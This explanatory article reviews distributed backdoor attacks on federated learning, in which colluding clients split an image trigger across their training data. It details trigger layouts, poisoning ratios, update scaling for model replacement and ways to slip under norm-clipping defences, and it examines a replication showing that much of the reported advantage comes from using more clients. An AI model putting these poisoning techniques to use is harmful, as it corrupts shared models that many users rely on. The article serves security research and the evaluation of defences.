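# Distributed Backdoor Triggers Split Across Colluding Clients in Federated Learning

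## Federated training, backdoors and attackers with several clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, which a central server merges into a shared model. Researchers at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) for mobile phones, where data is plentiful and private, and for tasks such as predicting the next word someone will type. Hospitals are in a similar position, since each holds medical images it cannot freely share.

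In federated training, nobody else can see how a participant trains, so a dishonest one can send changes that plant a hidden behaviour in everybody's model. An attacker who controls several participants can also divide this work among them, which security researchers call a distributed backdoor attack.

### One round of training

Federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues introduced, trains a model in rounds across participants called clients. In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each of them trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back an update, which is the trained model minus the model it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old model and begins the next round with a new random selection of clients.

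Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, the paper that introduced the attack with a divided trigger, write the server's step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the shared model at round t, and L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G(t) is the client's update. The sum runs over the n clients selected for the round. The server's learning rate, η, sets how far the shared model moves. When η = 1, the new shared model is the mean of the n local models.

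An example with a single parameter shows how much one client affects the global model. Suppose the parameter is 0.500, the server has selected ten clients, and η = 1. One client submits a change of +0.20, and the other nine submit small changes in both directions that add up to −0.05. The new value is 0.500 + (0.20 − 0.05)/10 = 0.515. The first client's change of 0.20 therefore raises the parameter by only 0.02. With η = 0.1, a value that Xie and colleagues use in some experiments, it raises the parameter by 0.002.

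The formula gives every selected client the same weight. The original version from McMahan and colleagues instead weights clients by how many training examples they hold. This makes statistical sense but creates a security risk because a client can lie about the number, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) mentions. If nine clients hold 500 images each and the tenth claims 4,500, the tenth gets half the total weight.

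Client sampling limits an attacker too, because a client contributes only when the server picks it. Xie and colleagues simulate 100 clients for their image experiments and select ten per round. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) use the same numbers in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), which re-tests the attack with tighter controls. With purely random selection, one malicious client gets into one round in ten on average. An attacker with four clients has at least one of them in about 35% of rounds, but all four land in the same round only about once in 18,700. An attacker using real phones would be more limited still, since McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to take part only a few times a day, while plugged in and on an unmetered wi-fi connection.

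### Uneven data, and what reaches the server

Clients hold different kinds and amounts of data. One person photographs dogs, another photographs food, and some people hardly use the camera. To imitate this with a public dataset, experimenters split the images using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. They usually draw a set of shares for each class, one share per client, and divide the images of that class accordingly. The parameter α controls how even the shares are, from nearly equal when α is large to concentrated in a few clients when it is small.

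CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. An even split over 100 clients would give each client 50 pictures of birds. At α = 0.5, the value that both Xie and colleagues and Lian and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, roughly half of the clients get fewer than 25 and a few get more than 200. For Tiny-imagenet, which has 200 classes, Xie and colleagues lower α to 0.01, and a handful of clients then hold nearly all the examples of any one class.

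This unevenness matters for security because it makes honest updates differ from each other. Every client pulls the model towards its own data, so an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a federated server should accept even inaccurate and unusual local models, because federated learning is meant to learn from diverse data. This diversity can also work against an attacker with several clients. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* that earlier work on defences observed that malicious clients with a shared goal tend to send more similar updates than honest clients do.

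In an ordinary data centre, someone who suspected tampering could search the training set for mislabelled pictures. In federated learning, the pictures stay on the clients and the server receives only model updates, because McMahan and colleagues designed the method to send the server the minimum needed to improve the model. The frameworks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined also do not verify that a client trained properly. Some systems use secure aggregation, which hides even the individual updates and reveals only their sum.

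### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose in advance when an input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the answer is called the target label. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves normally. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a street-sign detector that works well in general but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign.

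Most of the research uses a simpler trigger, a small patch on an image. For MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues use four short white bars near the top left corner, 16 pixels in all, with "2" as the target label. A malicious client adds the bars to some of its own training images and changes their labels to "2", whatever digit they show. It does this to 20 images in each batch of 64 and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger while still learning to read ordinary digits. Anyone who later adds the same bars to an image of a 7 should get the answer "2".

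A trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally in an image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model classify green cars as birds, so an attacker doesn't need to alter the picture when the model is used. Pixel patches, however, are easier to split into pieces and to measure.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack with two measures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target label once the trigger is added. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues use "bird" as the target label. The test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show birds. The experimenter excludes the birds, because the model should label them "bird" even without a backdoor, and adds the trigger to the remaining 9,000 images. If the model labels 8,100 of them "bird", the attack success rate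 is 90%. A model with no backdoor usually scores a little above zero, since it mistakes a few cats, aeroplanes or other objects for birds.

Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much without the other. When Xie and colleagues put the trigger on every image in the attackers' MNIST batches, the shared model classified every image as a "2". Its attack success rate was 100%, but its clean accuracy was about 10%, so whoever ran the system would notice at once that the model was broken.

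### One client, one very large update

Averaging dilutes a malicious client's update, and later rounds of honest training erase its remaining effect. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame the dilution by scaling up the malicious update. Since a client can send any numbers, an attacker who wants to replace the shared model with a backdoored model X can send X − G(t) multiplied by n/η, which cancels the server's factor of η/n. The honest updates interfere only a little, because they largely cancel each other out once the model is close to fully trained. In the single-parameter example, the client would send +2.0 instead of +0.20, and the new value would be 0.695 instead of 0.515, close to the target of 0.700. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplied by 100 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor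 task to almost 100% without hurting the main task, and the backdoor then gradually weakened.

The factor of 100 turns up again in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, but by a different route, and the notation can trip up anyone who reads the two papers side by side. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let n stand for all the clients, so with 100 clients and η = 1 they get 100/1. For Xie and colleagues n is the ten selected clients and η is 0.1 in the experiments that scale updates, which gives 10/0.1. (Xie and colleagues also print the ratio upside down, as η/N, though the value they actually use is the right way up.)

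Scaling makes the update very large, and Xie and colleagues warn that a large factor makes it easy to spot from its size. A server can also shrink any update that exceeds a size limit, which researchers call norm clipping. Sun (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that clipping mitigated backdoor attacks without hurting the model's overall performance. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. It also notes that when a lone client relies on repeated poisoning instead, the backdoor may fade from round to round.

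The other way to gain influence is to control more clients. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who scaled its updates needed to control 8 participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while one who only poisoned the training data needed 400. An attacker can therefore control more clients instead of scaling its updates, but in this task it needed roughly 50 times as many. Sun likewise reports that, in the absence of defences, success depends largely on the fraction of clients that are malicious. This matters for judging any attack that uses several clients, because some of its strength will come from the number of clients alone.

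### How one attacker comes to hold several clients

The easiest way for an attacker to control several clients is to register many accounts and run each as a separate participant. Security researchers call these fake identities Sybils. The method works wherever anyone can join, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated learning as designed for thousands or millions of users with no restrictions on eligibility. The attacker still needs training data for each fake client.

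The attacker can instead take over existing clients, for instance by infecting phones with malware that alters their learning software. These devices belong to real people and hold real data, so they look legitimate. In both cases, a single attacker controls all the malicious clients.

In collusion between organisations, by contrast, two or more genuine members of a federation, such as two banks or two hospitals, agree to sabotage the shared model. They have to trust each other to keep quiet, and they risk losing their reputations and contracts.

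Lian and colleagues associate Sybils and fleets of compromised devices with "cross-device" federations, which connect many devices, and colluding organisations with "cross-silo" federations, which connect a few institutions. This seems right as a rule of thumb, since phones aren't vetted, whereas a fake hospital would struggle to join a consortium whose members know one another. There are exceptions, because an attacker could also break into the computers of two real hospitals.

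The usual assumptions about the attacker's powers are the same however it got its clients. The attacker controls its clients' data, their training settings and the updates they send. It cannot change how the server combines updates or interfere with the training of honest clients.

The standard experiment, with four malicious clients out of 100, does not match federations of phones or of institutions especially well. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker would need a large malware campaign or a great many fake accounts to control 4% of the clients, which is 40,000. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single dishonest member already makes up 10%. Xie and colleagues come closer to the institutional case in an experiment on loan records with 51 clients, three of them malicious. Each client holds the loans of one US state or the District of Columbia.

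### Dividing the trigger

In a split-trigger attack, an attacker with several clients cuts the trigger into fragments and gives each client one of them, for example one white bar out of four, rather than having every client train on the whole trigger. No client's data then contains the complete pattern, but the shared model still gives the target label when all the fragments appear together on one input.

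The evidence on how well this works, and why, comes from simulations on public datasets. Xie and colleagues used handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs and loan records from Lending Club. Lian and colleagues used digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs, and state that they tested no deployed system.

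## How a trigger is split and planted, step by step

The attacker starts with a whole trigger. Xie and colleagues describe their image triggers by the width of each bar, the gap between bars, and the distance of the pattern from the top left corner. For MNIST these are 4, 2 and 0 pixels. With rows and columns numbered from zero, the four white bars fill columns 0 to 3 and 6 to 9 in rows 0 and 3. Each bar is one pixel high, so the whole trigger covers 16 of the image's 784 pixels.

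A decomposition rule then determines which part of the pattern each malicious client uses. In the MNIST experiment, each client gets one bar, so each fragment has 4 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), which builds a later attack on DBA, treats the number of fragments as a setting, m. When m = 1, the trigger stays whole and the attack is an ordinary single-attacker one. When m is very large, the fragments become too small to work well. Each additional fragment also requires another malicious client.

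### What each client trains on

Suppose a client has the top left bar. It marks and relabels 20 images in each batch of 64, as it would with the whole trigger, but it turns only that bar's four pixels white and leaves out the other three bars.

The bars change only 80 of the 50,176 pixels in a batch, or 0.16%, but almost a third of the images are now labelled "2" whatever they show. Anyone who could look at the data would notice the mislabelled digits long before the bars.

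Malicious clients also train differently. An honest MNIST client goes through its data once with a learning rate of 0.1, while a malicious one goes through it ten times at 0.05. With the average share of 600 images, the malicious client sees a marked image about 1,900 times before it sends anything to the server. The settings for the three image datasets are:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-imagenet |
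|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Pixels per fragment | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Pixels in the whole trigger | 16 | 24 | 80 |
| Marked images per batch of 64 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Target label | 2 | bird | bullfrog |
| Honest learning rate and passes | 0.1, 1 pass | 0.1, 2 passes | 0.001, 2 passes |
| Malicious learning rate and passes | 0.05, 10 passes | 0.05, 6 passes | 0.001, 5 or 10 passes |

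(The numbers of marked images come from the final conference paper. Lian and colleagues point out that the version submitted for review gives different ones.)

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker trains with a lower learning rate, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues also did. They explain that small steps keep the backdoored model close to the current shared model, and slower training also helped the backdoor last. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the backdoor weakened right after the attack and then recovered, because honest clients with their higher learning rate first pulled the model away from the attacker's solution.

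### The objective in symbols

Xie and colleagues write the goal of malicious client i as

w_i* = argmax over w_i of { Σ (j in S_poi) P[G(t+1)(R(x_j, φ_i*)) = τ; γ; I] + Σ (j in S_cln) P[G(t+1)(x_j) = y_j] }

Here w_i stands for the parameters of the client's local model, and "argmax" means the client looks for the parameters that maximize the expression in braces. The client's images are x_j, and their correct labels are y_j. The client divides the images into a set to mark, S_poi, and a clean set, S_cln, with no image in both.

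The function R draws a pattern on an image. φ_i* describes that pattern with the three numbers of the whole trigger and the rule that picks out client i's part. τ is the target label, P is a probability, and G(t+1) is the shared model after the server has combined the updates. The first sum is large when the shared model gives the target label to images with client i's fragment, and the second is large when the model still labels clean images correctly.

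A client multiplies its update by the scale factor γ. The poison interval I is the number of rounds between one malicious client's turn and the next.

No client can maximise this expression directly, because G(t+1) depends on updates it hasn't seen. In practice, each client trains its local model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and relies on the server's averaging to transfer what the local model learned to the global model.

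The formula uses each client's part of the trigger, φ_i*, and never the whole trigger, φ. Replacing φ_i* with φ would make it describe an attacker who uses the complete pattern. Each client plants its own small backdoor, and all four backdoors lead to the same label. No client trains the model to respond to all four bars together or to ignore a bar that appears alone, so any special response to the complete pattern has to come from the way these backdoors combine.

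To check for that response, Xie and colleagues measure attack success on test images with all four bars, then with each bar alone.

### The repeated schedule

Xie and colleagues try two ways of getting the malicious clients' updates into the model. In the first, Attack A-M (for multiple-shot), all four malicious clients take part in every round, along with six randomly chosen honest clients. The malicious clients don't scale their updates.

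With random selection, four attackers among 100 clients would fill an average of 0.4 of the ten places per round. Forced participation puts all four in every round, so they supply 40% of the updates being averaged, ten times their expected share. Xie and colleagues chose this setup to see differences between attacks quickly and to remove the luck of client selection. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it provides little evidence of how fast the attack would work against a server that picks clients at random.

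Even so, a single round changes the shared model only slightly. On CIFAR-10, where the server's learning rate η is 0.1, each malicious update moves the model by 1% of the change the client sent (η/n = 0.1/10). On MNIST, where η = 1, each update moves it by 10%. The backdoor therefore has to build up over many rounds, faster than honest training wears it down.

### The staged schedule

In the second schedule, Attack A-S (for single-shot), each malicious client sends only one, greatly enlarged update. On MNIST, the four clients send theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. The single attacker used for comparison sends its update in round 18, so that both attacks finish in the same round.

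The enlargement is the model replacement of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which a client with a backdoored model X submits γ(X − G(t)). For the image datasets, where γ = 100 and η = 0.1,

γη/n = 100 × 0.1 / 10 = 1

With this value in the server's averaging step, the old model cancels out:

G(t+1) = G(t) + 0.01 × [100 (X − G(t)) + the nine honest updates]
= X + 0.01 × (the nine honest updates)

The new shared model is the attacker's model plus a small correction, so nine of the ten clients have little effect in that round. In the earlier example with a single parameter, the client now sends +20.0, and the value moves from 0.500 to 0.6995, almost the 0.700 that the attacker wants.

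In the staged attack, the malicious clients alter the shared model one after another, and no two of their updates enter the same average. This differs from the usual picture, in which the server unknowingly assembles four fragments by averaging them. In round 12 the first client replaces the shared model with one that responds to the first bar. Two rounds later the second client receives that model, slightly altered by honest training, trains it on the second bar and replaces the shared model again. By round 18 all four clients have taken their turn. The model's response to the first bar has to survive three further replacements by clients who never train on it, and the low malicious learning rate may help with that.

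For the loan data, Xie and colleagues use γ = 30 because the model is easier to attack. This makes γη/n equal to 0.3, so each injection moves the shared model 30% of the way to the attacker's model.

Lian and colleagues re-ran the staged schedule on CIFAR-10 with injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, again with γη/n = 1. The replication is partial because they kept their own learning rate of 0.01 for both honest and malicious clients. Right after the last injection, attack success was between 90% and 98%, both with fragments and with the whole trigger. Scaling this strong can also make a run break down numerically, as happened in one of their single-attacker runs in the round of its injection.

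### How hidden a scaled update can be

In the staged schedule, a malicious client adds only 4 of the trigger's 16 pixels to its training data, which nobody inspects. It then sends the server an update 100 times its natural size. The server may well inspect that update, and its size could expose the attack. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore run their main tests against defences on the repeated schedule.

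Two of the advantages reported for DBA come from different experiments. The backdoor's persistence was measured with the staged schedule, and its ability to get past defences was measured mostly with the repeated one. These experiments therefore don't show that the attack has both advantages at once.

A server that limits the size of updates would weaken the staged attack as well as notice it. Suppose that X − G(t) is about as large as an honest update, and that the server shrinks any larger update to that size. The factor of 100 disappears, and each injection moves the shared model 1% of the way to X instead of all the way. With one update per client, the attack would have very little effect, which fits what Sun found about norm clipping.

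The attacker can adapt by scaling less. In a version described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the client sets γ to the largest permitted size, S, divided by the size of its own update, so that the submitted update sits exactly at the limit. The update passes a check on size, but the attacker can no longer fully replace the model. A higher limit leaves the attacker more influence.

Secure aggregation helps the attacker because it shows the server only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it leaves no way to detect a malicious model, which seems too strong for γ = 100. Nine honest updates add up to at most nine times the size of a typical one, so a sum dominated by an update of size 100 would stand out, though the server still couldn't tell which client had sent that update. Sun suggests that a size limit could work even under secure aggregation, given an efficient range proof,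 a cryptographic method for showing that a hidden number lies within set bounds.

The attack can also be detected from the shared model's accuracy. When Xie and colleagues used γ = 110 on Tiny-imagenet, the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack. A server with some labelled test images would detect this drop without inspecting any individual update.

### Choosing the scale factor

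Xie and colleagues varied γ and found that a larger factor raised attack success both immediately and after further rounds of honest training. On CIFAR-10, immediate success was already above 90% at γ = 40 and hardly changed beyond that, although larger values still made the backdoor last longer. Since γη/n is 0.4 at that point, the attacker can succeed, at least initially, by moving the shared model 40% of the way to the backdoored one instead of replacing it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found something similar in word prediction, where factors too small for full replacement still gave high backdoor accuracy and kept the submitted model closer to the shared one.

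The two papers report different effects on normal performance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that even scaling factors above full replacement did not break the word-prediction model. Xie and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop in the attack round on all three image datasets, most clearly with complex networks, but not on the loan data. They attribute the drop to scaling, which disturbs more parameters in a complex network.

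The arithmetic suggests another cause, because at γ = 100 the shared model is, for one round, nearly identical to one client's local model. Tiny-imagenet is split very unevenly, so that client has seen almost no images of most classes. After ten passes over such data, a model of any architecture could easily become much worse at recognizing the other classes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

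### Too close together, too far apart

The interval between injections mattered most at its extremes. When all four clients sent their scaled updates in the same round, the attack did poorly on every dataset. In the one-parameter example, four clients that each send +20.0 push the value from 0.500 to about 1.30, well past their shared target of 0.700. Real updates don't agree on every parameter, but they start from the same model and are trained toward the same label, so some overshoot is to be expected. Xie and colleagues also attribute the poor results to the combined scaling, which changes the model so much that it fails at its main task.

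The scaling causes this failure, not the split. Each malicious client in their implementation uses the same γ, as if it were the only one. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, several malicious clients in one round divide the work so that their updates add up to a single backdoored model. Four clients with γ = 25 each would bring the parameter in the example to 0.700.

Very long intervals can also fail, because the effect of the first fragments may fade from the shared model before the last one arrives. On MNIST and the loan data, Xie and colleagues found that an intermediate interval worked best, since it gives the model time to recover from one injection before the next. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-imagenet, intervals from 1 to 50 rounds gave similar results. They conclude that a fragment's effect can last a long time, because at an interval of 50 the first fragment is 150 rounds old when the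 fourth arrives.

A high score on the whole trigger does not prove that the model has retained all four bars. The test image carries all of them, including the one the last client has just planted, so a model that has partly forgotten the first bar could still score high by responding strongly to the last.

Tolerance for long gaps helps the attacker either way, because the attacker can't choose to have its clients selected in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random each round, it takes about 20 rounds on average for all four malicious clients to be selected at least once, and the gaps between their selections will be irregular.

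### How much of a batch to mark

Marking too many images can weaken the backdoor. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of marked images in each batch of 64, starting from one, attack success under the staged schedule first rose and then fell. A client that marks nearly every image trains a local model that performs poorly on the main task, and scaling then passes this poor model on to every client.

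When the malicious clients put the trigger on every image in a batch, the shared model took about 90 rounds to relearn its main task on CIFAR-10 and about 40 on Tiny-imagenet. The MNIST model classified every image as "2" and did not recover in the rounds that followed. The clean images in a malicious batch therefore disguise the attack and, in a schedule that replaces the shared model, also keep that model usable.

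### Waiting until the model has converged

Both schedules work better late in training. Xie and colleagues found that when the malicious clients took part in every round from the beginning, clean accuracy stayed low and the model had trouble converging. They therefore start the repeated schedule at round 10 for MNIST, 20 for Tiny-imagenet and 200 for CIFAR-10, once main-task accuracy has levelled off.

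There is a further reason to delay scaled updates, which they take from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Early in training, honest clients all teach the model the same common patterns, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later, each client mostly contributes patterns specific to its own data, so the honest updates cancel out. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon faded, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

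An attacker cannot choose when the server selects its clients, but it can wait to attack until the model is well trained. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that federated models keep training after they converge, for as long as they are in use, which leaves many late rounds for an attack. Experiments on split triggers assume the attacker has waited. The code that Xie and colleagues published starts the attack from clean, already trained models, and Lian and colleagues also start from a clean model trained by federated learning.

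## What splitting adds over using the whole trigger

Xie and colleagues presented DBA as a stronger attack than planting the whole trigger. On each of four datasets, they compared DBA with a single malicious client that trained on the whole trigger, testing both models on inputs carrying the whole trigger. Under the repeated schedule, DBA had the higher attack success rate on all four datasets. Its success rate also rose faster, and on MNIST it ended higher.

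Under the staged schedule, both attacks worked well right after the last injection, and their success rates diverged later as honest training weakened the backdoors. On MNIST, DBA still had an attack success rate of 89% after 50 rounds, while the single attacker's rate had fallen to 21%. The CIFAR-10 result was less clear because the single attacker's success rate dropped at first and then slowly rose.

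Xie and colleagues gave both attacks about the same number of trigger pixels, so DBA's advantage didn't come from altering more of them. DBA's total was 96.4% to 99.2% of the single attacker's, depending on the dataset. For the loan records, the "pixels" are altered entries in a table.

### Counting what goes into one round

Trigger pixels are only one part of what an attacker contributes to a round. Suppose each malicious MNIST client trains on one batch of 64 images. The single attacker marks 20 images with 16 pixels each, for 320 trigger pixels, and sends one update. Four DBA clients mark a total of 80 images with 4 pixels each, also for 320, but send four updates. The table adds four clients that all use the whole trigger, a group that Xie and colleagues left out of this comparison.

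| | One client, whole trigger | Four clients, one fragment each | Four clients, whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the server's average | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Marked images | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Trigger pixels per marked image | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Trigger pixels in total | 320 | 320 | 1,280 |

The comparison between DBA and the single attacker is confounded. DBA splits the trigger, but it also has four times as many updates and marked images and four times the weight in the average, so either the splitting or the larger scale could explain its success.

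Sun had already found that success against an undefended server depends largely on the fraction of clients that are malicious, so there was good reason to suspect that DBA's advantage came from its extra clients. A network learns a backdoor from examples that pair a pattern with the target label, and DBA supplies four times as many of them. Pixel count is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is to mount, because adding white pixels takes no effort, while each additional client requires another hacked phone or fake account.

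The four clients with the whole trigger form the same-attackers baseline, which distinguishes between the two explanations. Xie and colleagues come close to describing this baseline. In their abstract, they define the older, centralized attack as one in which "each party embeds the same global trigger during training", and they add in a footnote that it can poison several parties. In their experiments, however, they used one client for the centralized attack.

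The comparison is also uneven under the staged schedule. On MNIST, the single attacker's one injection replaced a clean model. The last DBA client injected in the same round, but three other malicious clients had already trained the model it received to output "2" for images with a bar near the same corner. That earlier training alone could make DBA's backdoor last longer.

Xie and colleagues examined this problem in an appendix by letting the single attacker inject as often as the group. According to Lian and colleagues, the single attacker marked a smaller share of its images in that test, the results were mixed across datasets, and the DBA paper itself calls the comparison not fully fair. The pixel rule is awkward here because, to stay at 320 pixels over four injections, a single MNIST attacker could mark only 5 images per batch instead of 20. It would then match DBA's number of updates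 but with fewer marked images. DBA still didn't win consistently, which is an early sign that the number of injections mattered a good deal.

Later work mostly kept the original design. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoor attacks by several clients and found none that compared fragments with the whole trigger on the same clients. Some later attacks make the effect of splitting even harder to isolate. The method in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, for example, uses 14 malicious clients by default, so comparing it with four-client DBA changes the number of malicious clients as well as the trigger.

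Lian and colleagues also read 15 papers that use DBA as a standard benchmark for a new defence or attack. Four of them ran a whole-trigger attack on as many clients as DBA, one by design and three as a by-product of the setup. None of the four presented this as a test of what splitting adds. The 15 papers are a hand-picked sample, but they come from leading security and machine-learning conferences.

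### Matching updates or matching pixels

Lian and colleagues say a fair comparison holds the attacker's budget constant, and they define that budget as five quantities: the number of malicious clients, the number of updates they submit, the number of marked images used to produce those updates, the total weight of the updates in the server's average, and the number of trigger pixels on the marked images.

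Two attacks are update-matched when they use the same number of updates and marked images and the same weight. They are pixel-matched when they use the same number of updates and marked pixels. A split trigger and a whole trigger can't be matched both ways at once. If four clients mark 80 images, the whole trigger marks 1,280 pixels in total and the fragments mark 320. To mark only 320 pixels with the whole trigger, the clients would have to mark 20 images.

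The update-matched comparison is the right one for an attacker who already controls four clients and has to decide whether to give them fragments or the whole trigger. If fragments do worse, the cause might be the splitting itself or just the fainter signal in each marked image, and pixel matching helps distinguish the two.

The original comparison between DBA and one attacker meets neither definition, since both require equal numbers of updates.

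### The same clients with and without the split

Lian and colleagues ran three versions of the attack side by side. In arm A, one malicious client trains on the whole trigger. In arm B, four clients do. In arm C, the same four clients train on one fragment each, as in DBA. The difference B − A is the resource effect, what the attacker gains from more clients with an unchanged trigger. The difference C − B is the splitting effect, what changes when the same clients get fragments. Xie and colleagues had measured the sum of the two:

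C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The experiment is paired, so for each of five random seeds (numbers that fix all the random choices in a run), the three arms have the same division of data, malicious clients and sequence of client selections. If arm B does better than arm A within a seed, luck in client selection can't be the reason.

Lian and colleagues kept DBA's client numbers and its compact trigger of four bars. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, their main runs used a small convolutional network (CNN), the usual type for images, and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). For CIFAR-10, they used two deeper CNNs, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The malicious clients didn't scale their updates.

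In the main setting, the attack lasts 200 rounds and the server selects malicious clients at random, as it does all others. Four malicious clients together send about 80 updates on average, and a single one sends about 20. In a second setting, the malicious clients take part in every round for 20 rounds, so four of them send 80 updates in total. In both settings, 100 rounds of honest training follow the attack. The experiment has 875 runs, including later additions and tests of defences. Of the 510 runs in the main part, 490 finished.

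The table gives the average attack success rates, in percent, for random participation without a defence.

| Dataset and network | Right after: A | B | C | 100 rounds later: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5 | 92.0 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 67.3 | 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 96.1 | 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 | 94.4 | 40.6 | 19.0 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
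| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.2 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 75.4 | 23.7 | 60.8 | 44.3 |

The ResNet-18 row shows how the original comparison could mislead by crediting splitting with a gain that came from using more clients. Four clients with fragments beat one client with the whole trigger by 34.9 percentage points right after the attack and by 26.4 points after 100 honest rounds. Four clients with the whole trigger beat the single client by 35.5 and 36.0 points. The splitting effect is therefore −0.6 points at first and −9.6 points later.

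### How large each effect is

Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the success rate in every seed of every configuration where they measured the effect. The smallest average gain, 7.5 points, came on the MNIST MLP under forced participation, where a single attacker already did well and left little room for improvement. The largest, 83.4 points, came from a later test on the Fashion-MNIST CNN with 14 attackers instead of four. Forced participation generally reduced the gain. On ResNet-18, the gain was 18.0 points right after the attack, because even a lone attacker reached 74% when the experimenter placed it in every round.

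Splitting the trigger helped the attack in some settings and hurt it in others. Where Lian and colleagues count both arms as equally well tuned, the effect ranged from −16.5 points, for VGG-11 after 100 honest rounds, to +18.5 points, for a version of the attack that puts the fragments in the four corners of the image instead of DBA's compact layout. With the compact layout, the largest gain was 12.5 points, on the Fashion-MNIST MLP under forced participation.

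On both CIFAR-10 networks, fragments did nearly as well as the whole trigger or somewhat worse at the end of the attack, and they then faded faster. This is evidence against the claim that splitting makes the backdoor more persistent. On ResNet-18, however, the difference after 100 rounds ranged from −26.2 to +4.3 points across the five seeds, so splitting helped in at least one. On VGG-11, fragments did worse than the whole trigger in every seed.

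Lian and colleagues conclude that DBA's reported advantage is mainly an effect of the attacker's budget, and the numbers support this. But splitting the trigger also matters. On VGG-11, the extra clients add 37.1 points after 100 rounds, and the split takes away 16.5, almost half as much. A difference of that size would still matter to an attacker or tester who has settled on four clients.

### Failures on the small convolutional networks

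In the table's CNN rows, splitting looks much worse than using the whole trigger. On MNIST, four clients with fragments reached 36.0% right after the attack, against 92.0% for the same clients with the whole trigger. They also did slightly worse than a single attacker. The 36.0% average had a standard deviation of 49 points because the attack worked almost perfectly in some runs, while in others the model hardly learned the backdoor at all.

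Most of this comes from how Lian and colleagues set the amount of local training. They tried two, four and six passes over the malicious clients' data on a trial seed and chose the smallest number that got arm B to 90%. Two passes were enough for the small networks. They had therefore tuned the setting to the whole trigger, and fragments turned out to need more training.

In repeat CNN runs with four or six passes, the fragments implanted the backdoor in four or five of the five seeds. Both attacks worked best with six passes. At that setting, the fragments led the whole trigger on Fashion-MNIST by 0.8 points right after the attack and 4.9 points after 100 rounds. On MNIST, they led by about 1.7 and 8.7 points. The 8.7-point lead is an average of differences ranging from −21.9 to +21.3, so it is very weak evidence about which attack lasts longer.

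The failures at two passes are also weak evidence about DBA as Xie and colleagues ran it, since their malicious MNIST clients made ten passes. But the failures do show that fragments can fail under a training schedule long enough for the whole trigger, which would be a drawback for an attacker whose clients must answer the server quickly.

The same tuning problem affects arm A, where it may exaggerate the resource effect. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the single attacker. On the small CNNs, a lone client might also do much better with six passes, which might shrink the gains of 50 to 65 points from adding attackers. This is less of a concern for CIFAR-10, where all arms already used six passes, the largest number tried.

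### With equal pixels

Part of the difference between arms B and C could come from the fainter signal in each marked image. To check this, Lian and colleagues added a version of arm B in which the four clients put the whole trigger on a quarter as many images, which brings its pixel total within 4% of the total for the fragments.

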